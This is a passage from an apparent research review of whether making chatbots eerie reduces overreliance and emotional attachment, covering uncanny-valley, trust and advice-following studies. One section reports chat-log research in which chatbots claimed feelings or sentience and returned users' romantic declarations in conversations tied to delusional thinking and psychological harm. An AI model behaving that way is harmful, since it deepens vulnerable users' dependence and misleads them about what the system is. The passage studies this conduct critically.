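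### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

The best international evidence on chatbots concerns human likeness and trust rather than unease. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. Everyone knew it was an AI. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated it 3.98 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

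They then tested different versions of the chatbot on 2,400 more people in six countries. One version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, factual style. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a local first name, varied its speed and the length of its answers, and asked warm follow-up questions. On average, people rated it 0.39 points more humanlike. The increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Ratings in Egypt and India may have had little room to rise because people there already found the ordinary chatbot very humanlike, but that can't explain the result in Japan, which was in the lower-rating group.

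A more humanlike chatbot design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust partly with a game in which players' choices affected how much money they received, so the differences between countries aren't limited to questionnaire answers.

A company could therefore make a chatbot mildly unsettling to Germans and find that Indian users hardly noticed. When people were asked why the chatbot did or did not seem human, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% its response speed, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. To make a text chatbot seem odd, a designer would probably have to change its timing and turn-taking, and pictures of androids and stories about machines with feelings offer little guidance on that.

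### Age

Older people seem to find nearly human faces less disturbing than younger people do. Tu (2019), in *The Uncanny Valley Revisited*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, surveyed 255 people online: 80 younger adults (average age 22), 87 middle-aged adults (average 50) and 88 people aged 60 or over (average 65). Each person looked through 84 pictures of robot faces, then rated a random selection of 15 on scales from −100 to 100. A journal version, *Age-Related Differences in the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2020), reaches the same conclusion with slightly different group sizes.

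Tu fitted curves to the average scores for each face. Among younger adults, liking peaked at 20 for fairly mechanical faces and fell to −39 for faces about three-quarters of the way along the humanlikeness scale. Among middle-aged adults, the dip was shallower, reaching −20 at roughly the same place. Among older adults, the best fit was a straight line, with liking rising as the faces became more humanlike.

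Ratings of trustworthiness and reliability followed much the same pattern. Younger people's scores fell from 17 for mechanical faces to −18 in the uncanny valley, and middle-aged people's scores also dipped, while older people's trust rose with humanlikeness. Older adults were also more willing to accept help or company from robots with more humanlike faces.

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure is 70, and a designer gave her chatbot an almost human face to make users wary. Based on Tu's results, she might trust it more than she would a cartoon robot. The face would put off her granddaughter but would not protect the woman herself, who probably takes more medicines. An obviously artificial face would be a better choice for her, although it would make her like the agent less rather than find it eerie.

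Care settings may weaken the reaction further. In one experiment in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (2020), Appel and colleagues found that a robot's apparent mind added less eeriness when readers learned that the robot worked in nursing. This effect also varied somewhat with participants' age, but not linearly.

Tu offers possible reasons for the missing valley. Older people may notice small flaws in faces less, or be less easily disgusted and less anxious. They may also care more about emotional support and assume that a mechanical-looking robot can't provide it. Tu did not test any of these explanations, and they have different implications for design. A user who can't see a flaw in a face might still hear one in a voice, while a user who wants emotional support might also welcome a warm but slightly odd voice.

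Humanlikeness explained only 10% of the variation in older people's liking, compared with 32% among younger adults. A gentle curve fitted the older group better than the straight line, though not significantly (p = .07), so they may have a shallow dip that 83 faces were too few to reveal. All the raters could complete an online questionnaire, and few in the oldest group were likely to be frail. A single survey also cannot separate age from generation. People who were 65 in 2019 grew up before computer-generated faces, and today's 25-year-olds may keep their aversion when they are old.

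General attitudes to robots don't predict who will experience an uncanny valley. Tu cites earlier work in which older adults were less curious about robots than younger adults and associated them more strongly with negative words. But when psychologists in Jena showed videos of robots to 30 people aged around 70 and 30 aged around 20, the older group was more positive, according to The Robot Report. An older person may be reluctant to own a robot and still prefer the one with the most humanlike face.

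Chatbots may be different. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of a chatbot's humanlikeness rose with age and then fell. The age terms in their equation, 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age², peak at 0.058 ÷ (2 × 0.0006), or about 48 years. These ratings measure how human the chatbot seemed, not whether people liked it, but they suggest that middle-aged users are the most likely to feel that somebody is there. Neither this study nor Tu's shows how a slightly odd chatbot would affect teenagers, whom Public Citizen especially wants to protect. Tu's youngest participants were 18.

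### Beliefs and temperament

People of the same age and country also differ. In *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025), people met four characters, from robotic to human-looking, in a virtual café. They found the moderately humanlike character the eeriest, and those who believed more strongly that human nature is unique found it eerier than others did. This belief made no such difference for the other characters. The pattern was similar in a virtual-reality headset and on an ordinary screen.

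Tu describes work by MacDorman and Entezari that linked stronger reactions to religious fundamentalism, anxiety and discomfort at reminders that humans are animals. If these links hold for chatbots, eeriness would be strongest in people already inclined to be wary of machines. A relaxed user who sees nothing special about being human would feel it least, and might most need a reason to check an answer. But anxious people may also be quicker to ask a chatbot for reassurance, and none of these studies measured both temperament and overreliance.

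### Repeated meetings

Most experiments can't show whether eeriness lasts, because people look at a picture once and leave. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviews 53 studies of eeriness and trust, most of which used still images or imagined scenarios.

Psychologists have two reasons to expect eeriness to fade. People tend to like neutral things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere exposure effect), and strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tend to weaken with repetition (affective habituation). But people who dislike a neighbour at first often dislike them more after frequent contact.

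Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, tested this with 58 Japanese students, each of whom talked to the same robot three times. Half met Geminoid HI-2, an android modeled on a real man, and half met Robovie R2, which has a head and arms but is plainly a machine. The researchers gave both robots a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements, which suited Robovie but clashed with the android's adult face. The first conversation was small talk. In the other two, the student applied for jobs as an engineer and a bank manager, hoping for extra pay. The robot either nodded along or shook its head and made a rude noise of indifference. An operator controlled the robot from another room.

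The students rated the robot behind a folding screen after each conversation, in a session that took about an hour. On a five-point scale, average eeriness fell from 3.25 after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third. This drop was about a quarter of the spread between individual ratings and was not quite statistically significant (p = .08). A timed sorting test of automatic associations showed no change, but it used the words "Interview Robot Robo" instead of a picture, so it may have measured feelings about robots in general.

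Złotowski and colleagues conclude that people quickly get used to an unfamiliar robot, but the students may simply have relaxed as they got used to the laboratory. If they had been getting used to an almost human face, the android's eeriness score should have fallen faster than Robovie's, but both fell by about the same amount and the android stayed eerier. The scale may also have contributed to the drop. It derives from Ho and MacDorman's eeriness index, which runs from words such as "boring" to words such as "shocking", and a third conversation with any robot is likely to be less shocking than the first.

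The robot's manners affected its eeriness almost as much as its appearance did. The rude robots averaged 3.30 and the friendly ones 3.03, while the android averaged 3.31 and Robovie 3.01. Friendliness made Robovie much better liked (4.15 against 3.26), but it did not make the android significantly better liked. Liking and eeriness were nearly unrelated (a correlation of −.13). A user could thus stop feeling uneasy about an agent, and lose any caution the unease had prompted, without growing fonder of it.

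A first impression may fade even faster than this. In an experiment by Paetzel and Castellano with 48 people, unease fell after the robot introduced itself. That helps a robotics company whose product briefly startles customers, but for Foley it means part of the warning may be gone before the user asks anything important.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over weeks, and they used robots rather than the voice and text agents that people now talk to daily. Surveys that compare people with more and less experience give a rough idea of whether experience matters. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that heavy and light users of AI saw the chatbot as about equally humanlike. In Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, people who knew more about robots or had met more of them were no more comfortable with them, after controlling for country and other differences.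 MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho found that people with more experience of robots preferred them slightly more, with correlations of .13 in the United States and .15 in Japan, but this may be because people who like robots seek them out.

These comparisons suggest that general experience with machines does little to change how people react to a new one. They don't show how people react to the same agent after a hundred days of use, which is what matters for a chatbot. Bartneck expected his results to change within ten years as androids became familiar from the media. Castelo and Sarvary later got different results, but they asked different questions, so comparing the two experiments can't show that people's feelings changed.

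### Heavy users

If eeriness fades with use, it fades soonest for the people who use an agent most. Suppose, for illustration, that unease halves every ten conversations. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week still feels about three-quarters of the original unease after a month. Someone who uses it ten times a day feels half after one day and less than 1% after a week. The daily user has far more chances to act on a wrong answer, and any attachment they form to the chatbot, as users of companion apps may, would develop mostly after the unease had gone.

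Heavy users may also be people who never felt much unease. Those who dislike an odd voice will tend to stop using it, so after a few months the remaining users will be mostly people it doesn't bother. A company that surveyed them might conclude that people had got used to the voice, when the uneasy ones had left. To tell whether users had adapted or left, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first conversation and keep asking those who quit.

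A designer could try to keep an agent eerie by changing the oddity every few weeks, or by making the agent behave strangely only occasionally. Złotowski and colleagues found that rudeness made even the plain robot eerier, which gives some reason to try changing an agent's manner. But rudeness also made that robot much less likeable, and a user annoyed by it may ignore a correct warning. Each new oddity would also have to unsettle most users mildly, and designers can't yet do that reliably with even one.

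## Does eeriness reduce reliance on bad advice?

A voice that stayed unsettling for months would protect users from bad advice only if it changed which answers they accept. Users who become more suspicious of everything an AI tells them may end up better or worse informed, depending on how often the AI is right and what they do instead of believing it.

### When suspicion pays

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability p, and a user who sets its answer aside gets the question right with probability q. If she accepts its answers at a rate a, whether they are right or wrong, then:

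accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a user would be right 60% of the time without it. If she accepts 95% of its answers, her accuracy is 79% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6). If an eerie voice cuts her acceptance to 75%, her accuracy falls to 75%. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same cut raises her accuracy from 50.5% to 52.5%. Making users equally suspicious of every answer therefore helps only when the AI is less accurate than they would be without it.

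An eerie voice might also make her choosier. Write r for the share of right answers she accepts and w for the share of wrong ones:

accuracy = p × r + [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − w)] × q

If she accepts 90% of the better AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, she rejects 18% of its answers and gets 60% of those questions right. Adding these to the 72% of questions where she accepts a right answer gives her an accuracy of 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.6, or 0.828. That is higher than the 0.79 she got by accepting nearly everything.

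Rejecting a right answer hurts her only if she would have got the question wrong herself, and rejecting a wrong one helps only if she would have got it right. Unease therefore pays when:

(fall in w) ÷ (fall in r) > p(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − p)q]

For this user and the 80% AI, the right-hand side is about 2.7, so unease has to reduce her acceptance of wrong answers at least 2.7 times as much as her acceptance of right ones. Unease has to be more selective when the AI is more accurate. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the figure is 12.7.

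Foley's best reply is that q need not be the accuracy of the user's own guess. If unease makes the woman with high blood pressure call a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, then cutting her acceptance of an 80% accurate AI from 95% to 75% raises her accuracy from about 0.81 to 0.84, even if she is no better at spotting errors. If she feels uneasy but takes the tablets anyway, she gains nothing. The formula also overstates her accuracy a little, because it assumes that she does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, but she and the AI often both get hard questions wrong.

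### Trust ratings and trust games

Most researchers have asked the simpler question of whether people trust eerie agents less. Alipour and colleagues found 53 studies that measured both reactions to nearly human agents and some form of trust, and 41 of them tested whether the two were connected. Researchers reported a direct effect in 17 of these. In 24 they reported an effect that depended on something else, such as the user's age or the agent's job, or that worked through another factor. In ten studies they reported both kinds of effect, and in another ten they found none. Of the remaining 12 studies, seven failed to produce an uncanny valley, and five measured eeriness and trust without testing the link.

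The results look different when the studies are grouped by what they measured.

| What the researchers measured | Studies testing the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Related judgements, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intentions, such as following advice or using the agent again | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

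Direct effects were common when people rated how much they trusted an agent, and much rarer when they said what they would do. People's stated trust in AI often doesn't match how they use it, so the bottom row matters more for overreliance. However, some of the studies in that row asked about buying a product or meeting the agent again.

These counts are weak evidence of how strong the link is. Alipour and colleagues recorded what researchers claimed in each study without checking whether the data supported it, and they included some effects that had been suggested but never tested statistically. Fourteen of the 53 studies had fewer than 50 participants, and only seven justified their sample size with a power analysis, a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect.

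Only seven studies measured behavior, and none used behavior to measure trust during a live encounter with an agent. Three used trust games, and one had people choose between safe and risky investments. In another, 21 people in a brain scanner chose whether to receive a gift from a human or an artificial agent. In the other two, people played a live game with a robot, but the studies measured how competent the robot seemed.

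Alipour and colleagues consider Mathur and Reichling's *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016) the strongest of the seven. Participants rated photographs of real robots' faces for humanlikeness and then for likeability, on a scale from unfriendly, unpleasant and creepy to friendly, pleasant and not creepy. The ratings formed an uncanny valley. In the main experiment, an investment game, each player saw a robot's face and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to it. In such games, the money grows and the partner decides how much to give back, so handing over a lot makes sense only if the player expects fair treatment. The amounts roughly followed the likeability curve and dipped for robots in the valley, whatever emotion the face showed. Mathur and Reichling found the same pattern with faces they had composed digitally to control features such as eye size.

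They conclude only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behaviour. The game has little in common with a medical question, because a player has to judge the robot's motives by guessing whether it will share the money. The robot gives no advice that a wary player could rightly or wrongly reject. The experiment fits the idea that an eerie agent makes people suspicious of its intentions.

Trust may also depend on different impressions than kindness does. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, people played games with bots pictured as extremely machinelike to extremely humanlike. Trust depended on how capable of planning and acting a bot seemed, and generosity depended on how capable of feeling it seemed. If so, a chatbot that unsettles people by talking about its feelings might affect how kindly they treat it more than how much they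 trust it.

Weisman and Peña (2021), in *Face the Uncanny*, produced eeriness in an unusual way, by showing people a talking avatar with their own face. The avatar did not lower trust directly. It made people feel more eeriness, and that in turn went with lower trust in the AI's messages. Researchers estimate such an indirect effect by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = rise in eeriness due to the face × change in trust per point of eeriness

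Experimenters can control which face people see but not how uneasy they feel, so the change in trust per point may partly reflect people who already distrusted AI and therefore found its faces creepy. Weisman and Peña also measured affect-based trust, which depends more on feeling comfortable with someone than on judging them competent.

The agent's job matters too. In an experiment by Jung and colleagues (2021), described by Alipour and colleagues, 505 people saw pictures of five increasingly humanlike robots, each presented as either a tutor or a hotel clerk. The almost human robot made people most uneasy. People rated robots of intermediate humanlikeness as less trustworthy in their jobs, but the dip was smaller for tutors. This is the opposite of what would support Foley's view, because people rely on tutors for answers more than they rely on hotel clerks for them.

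Sometimes people trust an eerier agent about as much as a less eerie one. In a dissertation experiment by Kim (2022), 119 people met either a cartoonish or a hyper-realistic avatar. They rated the realistic one more uncanny and freakier, but about equally trustworthy and likeable, and they were about as willing to befriend it. Alipour and colleagues report that a check confirmed the difference in eeriness, but elsewhere they list the experiment among failed attempts to produce eeriness. If the attempt did fail, the result is not evidence about the effects of eeriness. Even if it worked, an experiment with about 60 people per avatar would miss a medium-sized difference in trust roughly one time in five.

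Realism may no longer make avatars eerie. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag tested AI-generated avatars that present science to the public. Their 491 participants found the more realistic avatars more trustworthy, which contradicts the uncanny valley hypothesis.

### Eerie doctors

A few experiments come closer to the cold remedy case because the eerie agent gives advice. Dai and MacDorman (2021) had 441 people consult a virtual doctor, who appeared in one of five forms, from a cartoon to a recording of a real person. In some versions the doctor was friendly and empathetic and made eye contact, and in others the doctor had a poor manner. Before the consultation, people found the 3D-animated doctor significantly eerier than the cartoon or the real one. Afterwards, eeriness made no significant difference to how competent the doctor seemed or whether people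 intended to follow the advice. The doctor's manner did make a difference, because a kind doctor seemed warmer, a warmer doctor seemed more competent, and people were more inclined to follow the advice of a doctor who seemed competent.

Alipour and colleagues note that Dai and MacDorman's experiment had too few participants to rule out an effect of the doctor's appearance on people's intentions. Sartore and Signori give a firmer answer in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*. They showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation either to have a mammogram or to begin psychotherapy. Some read that it came from a human physician or psychotherapist, while others saw the same text with a hyper-realistic avatar of that person, clearly labelled as AI.

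Sartore and Signori report that the women found the AI eerier than the human, less trustworthy (5.08 against 5.73 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less accurate. Yet their intention to act averaged 4.82 with the AI and 4.72 with the human. Judging by the spread of the answers, the AI could have lowered intention by at most about a quarter of a point. Intention differed far more by topic, averaging 5.50 for advice about mammograms and 4.11 for advice about psychotherapy.

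Their table gives the human the higher eeriness score, 5.25 against 4.38, but they say the opposite in the text. Higher scores may mean less eerie. If they don't, their main claim about eeriness is wrong, although the lower trust ratings would remain.

Sartore and Signori think the women attended to the message because it concerned their own health, so it mattered less who delivered it. They didn't test this against low-stakes advice. They also mention a study of cancer screening in which AI avatars did lower people's intention to act. They suggest disclosure explains the difference, since they labelled their avatar openly while earlier researchers had hidden the AI or only hinted at it.

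These results are reassuring for people who fear that an unsettling AI would lead patients to ignore sound advice, but discouraging for Foley. If women follow a recommendation from a source they find eerie and distrust, they might follow a bad one just as readily. Neither experiment included bad advice, and both recorded only what people said they intended to do.

People may respond more to what an adviser says than to how it looks. Patel and MacDorman (2015) found that the content of advice influenced compliance more than the adviser's appearance or apparent trustworthiness. Alimardani and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a voice that didn't suit its appearance and found no significant effect on trust. Kulms and Kopp (2019) found that people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. This result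 is encouraging, because users who already judge advice on its merits have less need for a feeling that warns them.

### Machinelike agents

Designers could make an AI plainly mechanical to avoid eeriness, but some evidence suggests that people would then defer to it more, not less.

Psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments on how people respond to humanlike and robotic AI agents, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed their answers less often when they thought the agent was more humanlike. In the second, an AI with a voice took part in moral decisions, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. People liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

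The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. People who played with a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while cooperation stayed steady among those who played with a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent when it failed to cooperate. The last experiment used a driving simulation with a self-driving car, and people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

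Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to think of machines as more objective than people. Georgia Tech presents the result as useful for devices such as robotic guide dogs, whose users need to comply to stay safe. But the same deference would make a robotic chatbot more dangerous when it is wrong. The buzz that Schneier and Raghavan want in AI voices could help callers recognize that they are talking to a machine, but it could also make them more likely to believe its false claims.

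This evidence deserves only moderate weight. Georgia Tech doesn't report the number of participants, the effect sizes, or how often the AI's answers were right. In the trivia experiment, people's ratings of humanlikeness correlated with their behaviour, so something else about the participants, such as their confidence, could explain both.

Scott-Sharoni compared a humanlike agent that people liked with a robotic one that they liked less, which doesn't mean they found it eerie. Her experiments show that people will follow an agent they don't much like, but not how they respond to an eerie one.

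#### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) shows how far people will defer to a machine that has no relevant knowledge. Participants pretended to operate an armed drone, after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking the occupants as enemies or civilian allies. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or ally. A robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again, and then the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

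The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, agreeing with the participant in half the rounds and disagreeing in the other half. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their judgement in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% on their own and fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed their judgement 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

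In the formula, p is 0.5 and q is about 0.7, so the AI is worse than its user. Any unease that made people ignore the robot more often would have helped them, even without making them more discerning. They did show a little discernment unprompted. They were less likely to give in when their first answer was correct, and those who stood firm had initially been more confident than those who gave in (66 versus 49 on a scale to 100).

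Changing the robot's design made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room swayed people no more than one on a screen. In the second experiment, the researchers compared three virtual robots:

- a humanoid that talked, gestured and reacted to the participant's choices, whose disagreement led people to reverse 67.9% of the time
- a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same words, at 68.9%
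- the same machine showing its opinion only in a text box, at 65.1%

The talking robots were thus slightly more persuasive than the text box, which is the opposite of what Scott-Sharoni found for humanlike agents. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that an agent's persuasiveness depends on whether it seems suited to the task. A plain machine may look well qualified to classify images, while a humanlike one may do better at reading someone's intentions. In both experiments, participants deferred more if they thought the robot was intelligent. None of the three robots was designed to be eerie, and participants rated them fairly likeable, so the experiments leave open whether an eerie robot would have been easier to ignore. People might well have still deferred to an eerie robot if it seemed intelligent.

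Making an AI seem more capable of letting people down might also lower trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* argues that people especially dislike betrayal, and that only something with a will of its own can betray them. Giving an AI a name, a gender and a voice may make it seem more able, but it also increases the fear of betrayal, and either effect could be stronger. The article suggests that designers could adjust how much agency an AI appears to have where overreliance is a danger. This theory has no experiment behind it, and the small advantage of Holbrook's talking robots suggests that the impression of ability may be the stronger effect.

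### Taking away the warmth

A milder alternative to Foley's proposal is to make chatbots less friendly. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that had already answered them. By design, each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. One chatbot was neutral. The other gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further.

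The questions were hard enough that real chatbots got them wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. People could use a search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

The warm chatbot about doubled the odds that people would agree with wrong answers (an effect of 0.72 in log-odds). Someone who would have accepted a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot half the time would accept it from the warm one about 67% of the time. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers (p = .030), but it was nearly as large for right answers, at 0.66, and just missed significance (p = .057). The simplest reading is that warmth raised acceptance of all answers. Removing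 it would then lower a in the formula without making users more discerning, which fits the finding that warmth had no significant effect on accuracy.

Warmth didn't change whether people checked other sources, either. Checking seemed to be a habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, and the question made almost no difference. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Since warmth had no effect, a slightly eerie voice may not get habitual non-checkers to look things up either, though Yazan and colleagues didn't test one.

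Participants' doubts about the chatbot are the closest thing in this experiment to the wariness Foley wants. After each question, participants rated how hard it must have been for the chatbot. Those who gave higher ratings agreed with the chatbot less, and the drop was nearly as large when it was right as when it was wrong. Their doubt more than doubled their odds of being correct when the chatbot was wrong, and cut those odds to about a fifth when it was right. Overall, doubt made them slightly less accurate. Some may have rated a question as hard for the chatbot only because they had already disagreed with its answer.

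The chatbot was right half the time, so doubting it could lower overall accuracy only if people's alternative was right less often. People who opened more websites didn't give better answers, perhaps because many sites repeated the mistakes that had misled the chatbot. People who consulted other AI systems did better. When the chatbot was wrong, so did people who knew more about chatbots. An uneasy user who checks the chatbot's answer can still be misled by the source she checks it against.

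Yazan and colleagues compared a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one. People rated the friendly chatbot's warmth 5.66 on a seven-point scale and the neutral one's 4.78. The neutral chatbot wasn't eerie, and an unsettling one could have a larger effect or a different kind of effect.

### Eeriness and advice quality together

None of these experiments measured eeriness while giving people advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Holbrook et al. and Yazan et al. controlled whether the advice was right but did not measure eeriness. Dai and MacDorman, and Sartore and Signori, measured eeriness but gave everyone the same kind of sound advice. Mathur and Reichling measured behaviour towards unsettling faces that gave no advice. So nobody in this literature has measured how much eeriness lowers r and w, the two rates that determine whether it helps.

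Yazan and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to test this. A chatbot would speak its answers in a warm human voice, a plainly mechanical one and a slightly unsettling one. Without the mechanical voice, researchers could not tell whether a fall in acceptance came from the voice sounding eerie or just artificial. Listeners would give each voice separate ratings for eeriness and likeability, and would answer each question before and after hearing the chatbot.

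Such an experiment would have to be large. If the eerie voice cut acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 385 people per voice, each judging one wrong answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number, though not in proportion, because people who accept one answer tend to accept others. Researchers would need still more people to show that acceptance fell further for wrong answers than for right ones. They would also have to record whether people who rejected an answer then guessed, gave up or asked somebody who knew.

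## Does eeriness weaken emotional attachment?

People can doubt what a chatbot tells them and still be attached to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) quotes a user who told a chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied, but who stayed because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Even if unease had made this user check every answer, the attachment might have remained as strong.

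Attachment and reliance affect each other. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes interviews and conversations in which users of companion chatbots came to treat their companion's judgement and advice as reliable. A design that weakened attachment might therefore also reduce overreliance, but it would have to act on whatever creates the attachment.

### What people become attached to

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied teenagers' Reddit posts to find the sources of attachment. They collected posts from 260 communities and used a language model to pick out those that seemed to come from someone aged 13 to 17. They then sorted 17,053 quotations from the remaining 3,930 posts into themes. They conclude that a companion feels like a partner in a relationship when it has three qualities.

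The first is responsiveness, meaning that the companion answers immediately and in words that fit what the user has just said. One teenager valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment.

Memory gives users a shared past with their companions. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said she felt closer to her companion because it learned more about her the longer they talked. Teenagers on Reddit reminded characters of past events they had forgotten and copied old conversations into new accounts. One wrote that the same character on another service would not feel like the same companion.

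The third quality is the impression that somebody is there, which comes from a stable personality and apparent feelings. Users recognized their companions by small habits such as favourite emojis and excited punctuation. Some characters acted upset when a user planned to be away. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the teenager knew it wasn't real.

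Adults react similarly. Most of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) described their bond with the chatbot as similar to a human relationship or stronger, though they knew a company had built it. Some felt morally responsible for their companion whether or not they believed it had humanlike abilities.

These accounts show what attachment is like for people who write or talk about it, but not how common it is. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi used a language model to infer posters' ages from their writing, and in a test on 1,000 posts it missed about a quarter of the teenagers. An earlier paper, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), examined 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many described withdrawal, relapse and lost sleep. But the researchers found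 the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", so teenagers who used the app without trouble were unlikely to appear.

#### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs rather than people's accounts of their conversations. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or their families, supplied logs containing 391,562 messages. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and one of the users died by suicide. A language model labelled every message with codes such as "implies that the chatbot is sentient", and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand.

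The chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and did so in every log but one. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

To see which messages came before long conversations, Moore and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

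ln(messages remaining) = a + b × code + c × position

Here *code* is 1 if a message contains a particular kind of content, such as a declaration of love, and 0 otherwise, and *position* is how far through the conversation the message comes. The rest of the conversation is about eᵇ times as long after a message with the code as after one without it. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

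The equation cannot show that declarations of love keep people talking, because people already absorbed in a chatbot may both talk longer and make such declarations more often. All 19 users had come to harm, so there were no contented users to compare them with. The number of users who expressed romantic interest is also uncertain, since Moore and colleagues report 19 in their results and 15 in their discussion.

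### What an eerie design would change

An eerie face or voice would not change how quickly an AI companion replies or what it remembers about the user. If a lonely man talks every evening to a companion whose voice pauses in the wrong places, it still answers at once and remembers that his daughter has an exam on Friday.

Unease could affect the impression that somebody is there, though not always in the way Foley would want. A flat, wrongly timed voice might remind the man that nobody is listening. But Gray and Wegner found that machines can be eerie because they seem able to feel, and people might become more attached to a companion like that. Several users in the chat logs worried that a company would erase their "conscious" chatbot and devised rituals and coded messages to preserve it.

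A consistent oddity may also become part of the companion's personality. Teenagers missed a character's exact punctuation, so the man might come to love the misplaced pauses. If an engineer corrected them, the man could feel that the company had replaced his companion with a stranger.

A designer could keep the companion unsettling by changing it from time to time, but such changes are what hurt attached users most. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes people who had grown used to a companion's affection and were distressed when its behaviour changed. After a model update, one teenager said the character was dead. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Users attached to GPT-4o's personality protested, and the company restored the model for paying customers.

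Grief of this kind is a sign of a strong bond, but users respond to it differently. In the Character.AI posts, some teenagers cut down or quit after the company restricted the app in ways that frustrated them, while others left because they had recognized the harm or become busier offline. Elsewhere on Reddit, a user who could not bear to wait for a service to come back built a replacement with an AI coding tool. If a companion suddenly turned strange, some users might likewise break away from it, while others might try to replace it.

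### Experiments on befriending

The most direct evidence concerns people deciding whether to begin a friendship. *Uncanny Valley Effects on Friendship Decisions in Virtual Social Networking Service* (Shin, Song and Chock, 2019) reports a study in which 134 people online saw avatars made with a 3D scanner. The avatars were either cartoonish or hyper-realistic, and either still or moving. Realism and movement made them eerier. People who found an avatar eerier trusted its user less, and those who trusted the user less tended to reject the user's friend request.

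A paper by Shin, Kim and Biocca (2019), *The uncanny valley*, adds a possible reason. Its participants thought less about the person behind an eerie avatar and judged that person's personality less accurately. If unease stops people from getting to know someone, it could keep a bond from forming. Both papers describe an experiment with 134 people and the same kinds of avatar, so they may use the same data.

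The avatar in these experiments represented an unknown human, so the result may not apply to AI companions. Someone who turns down a stranger's friend request loses very little and may avoid a fraud, whereas someone who installs a companion app has already decided to look for company. The result is uncertain even for human strangers, because Kim's dissertation experiment, which also compared a cartoonish avatar with a hyper-realistic one, found people about equally willing to befriend either.

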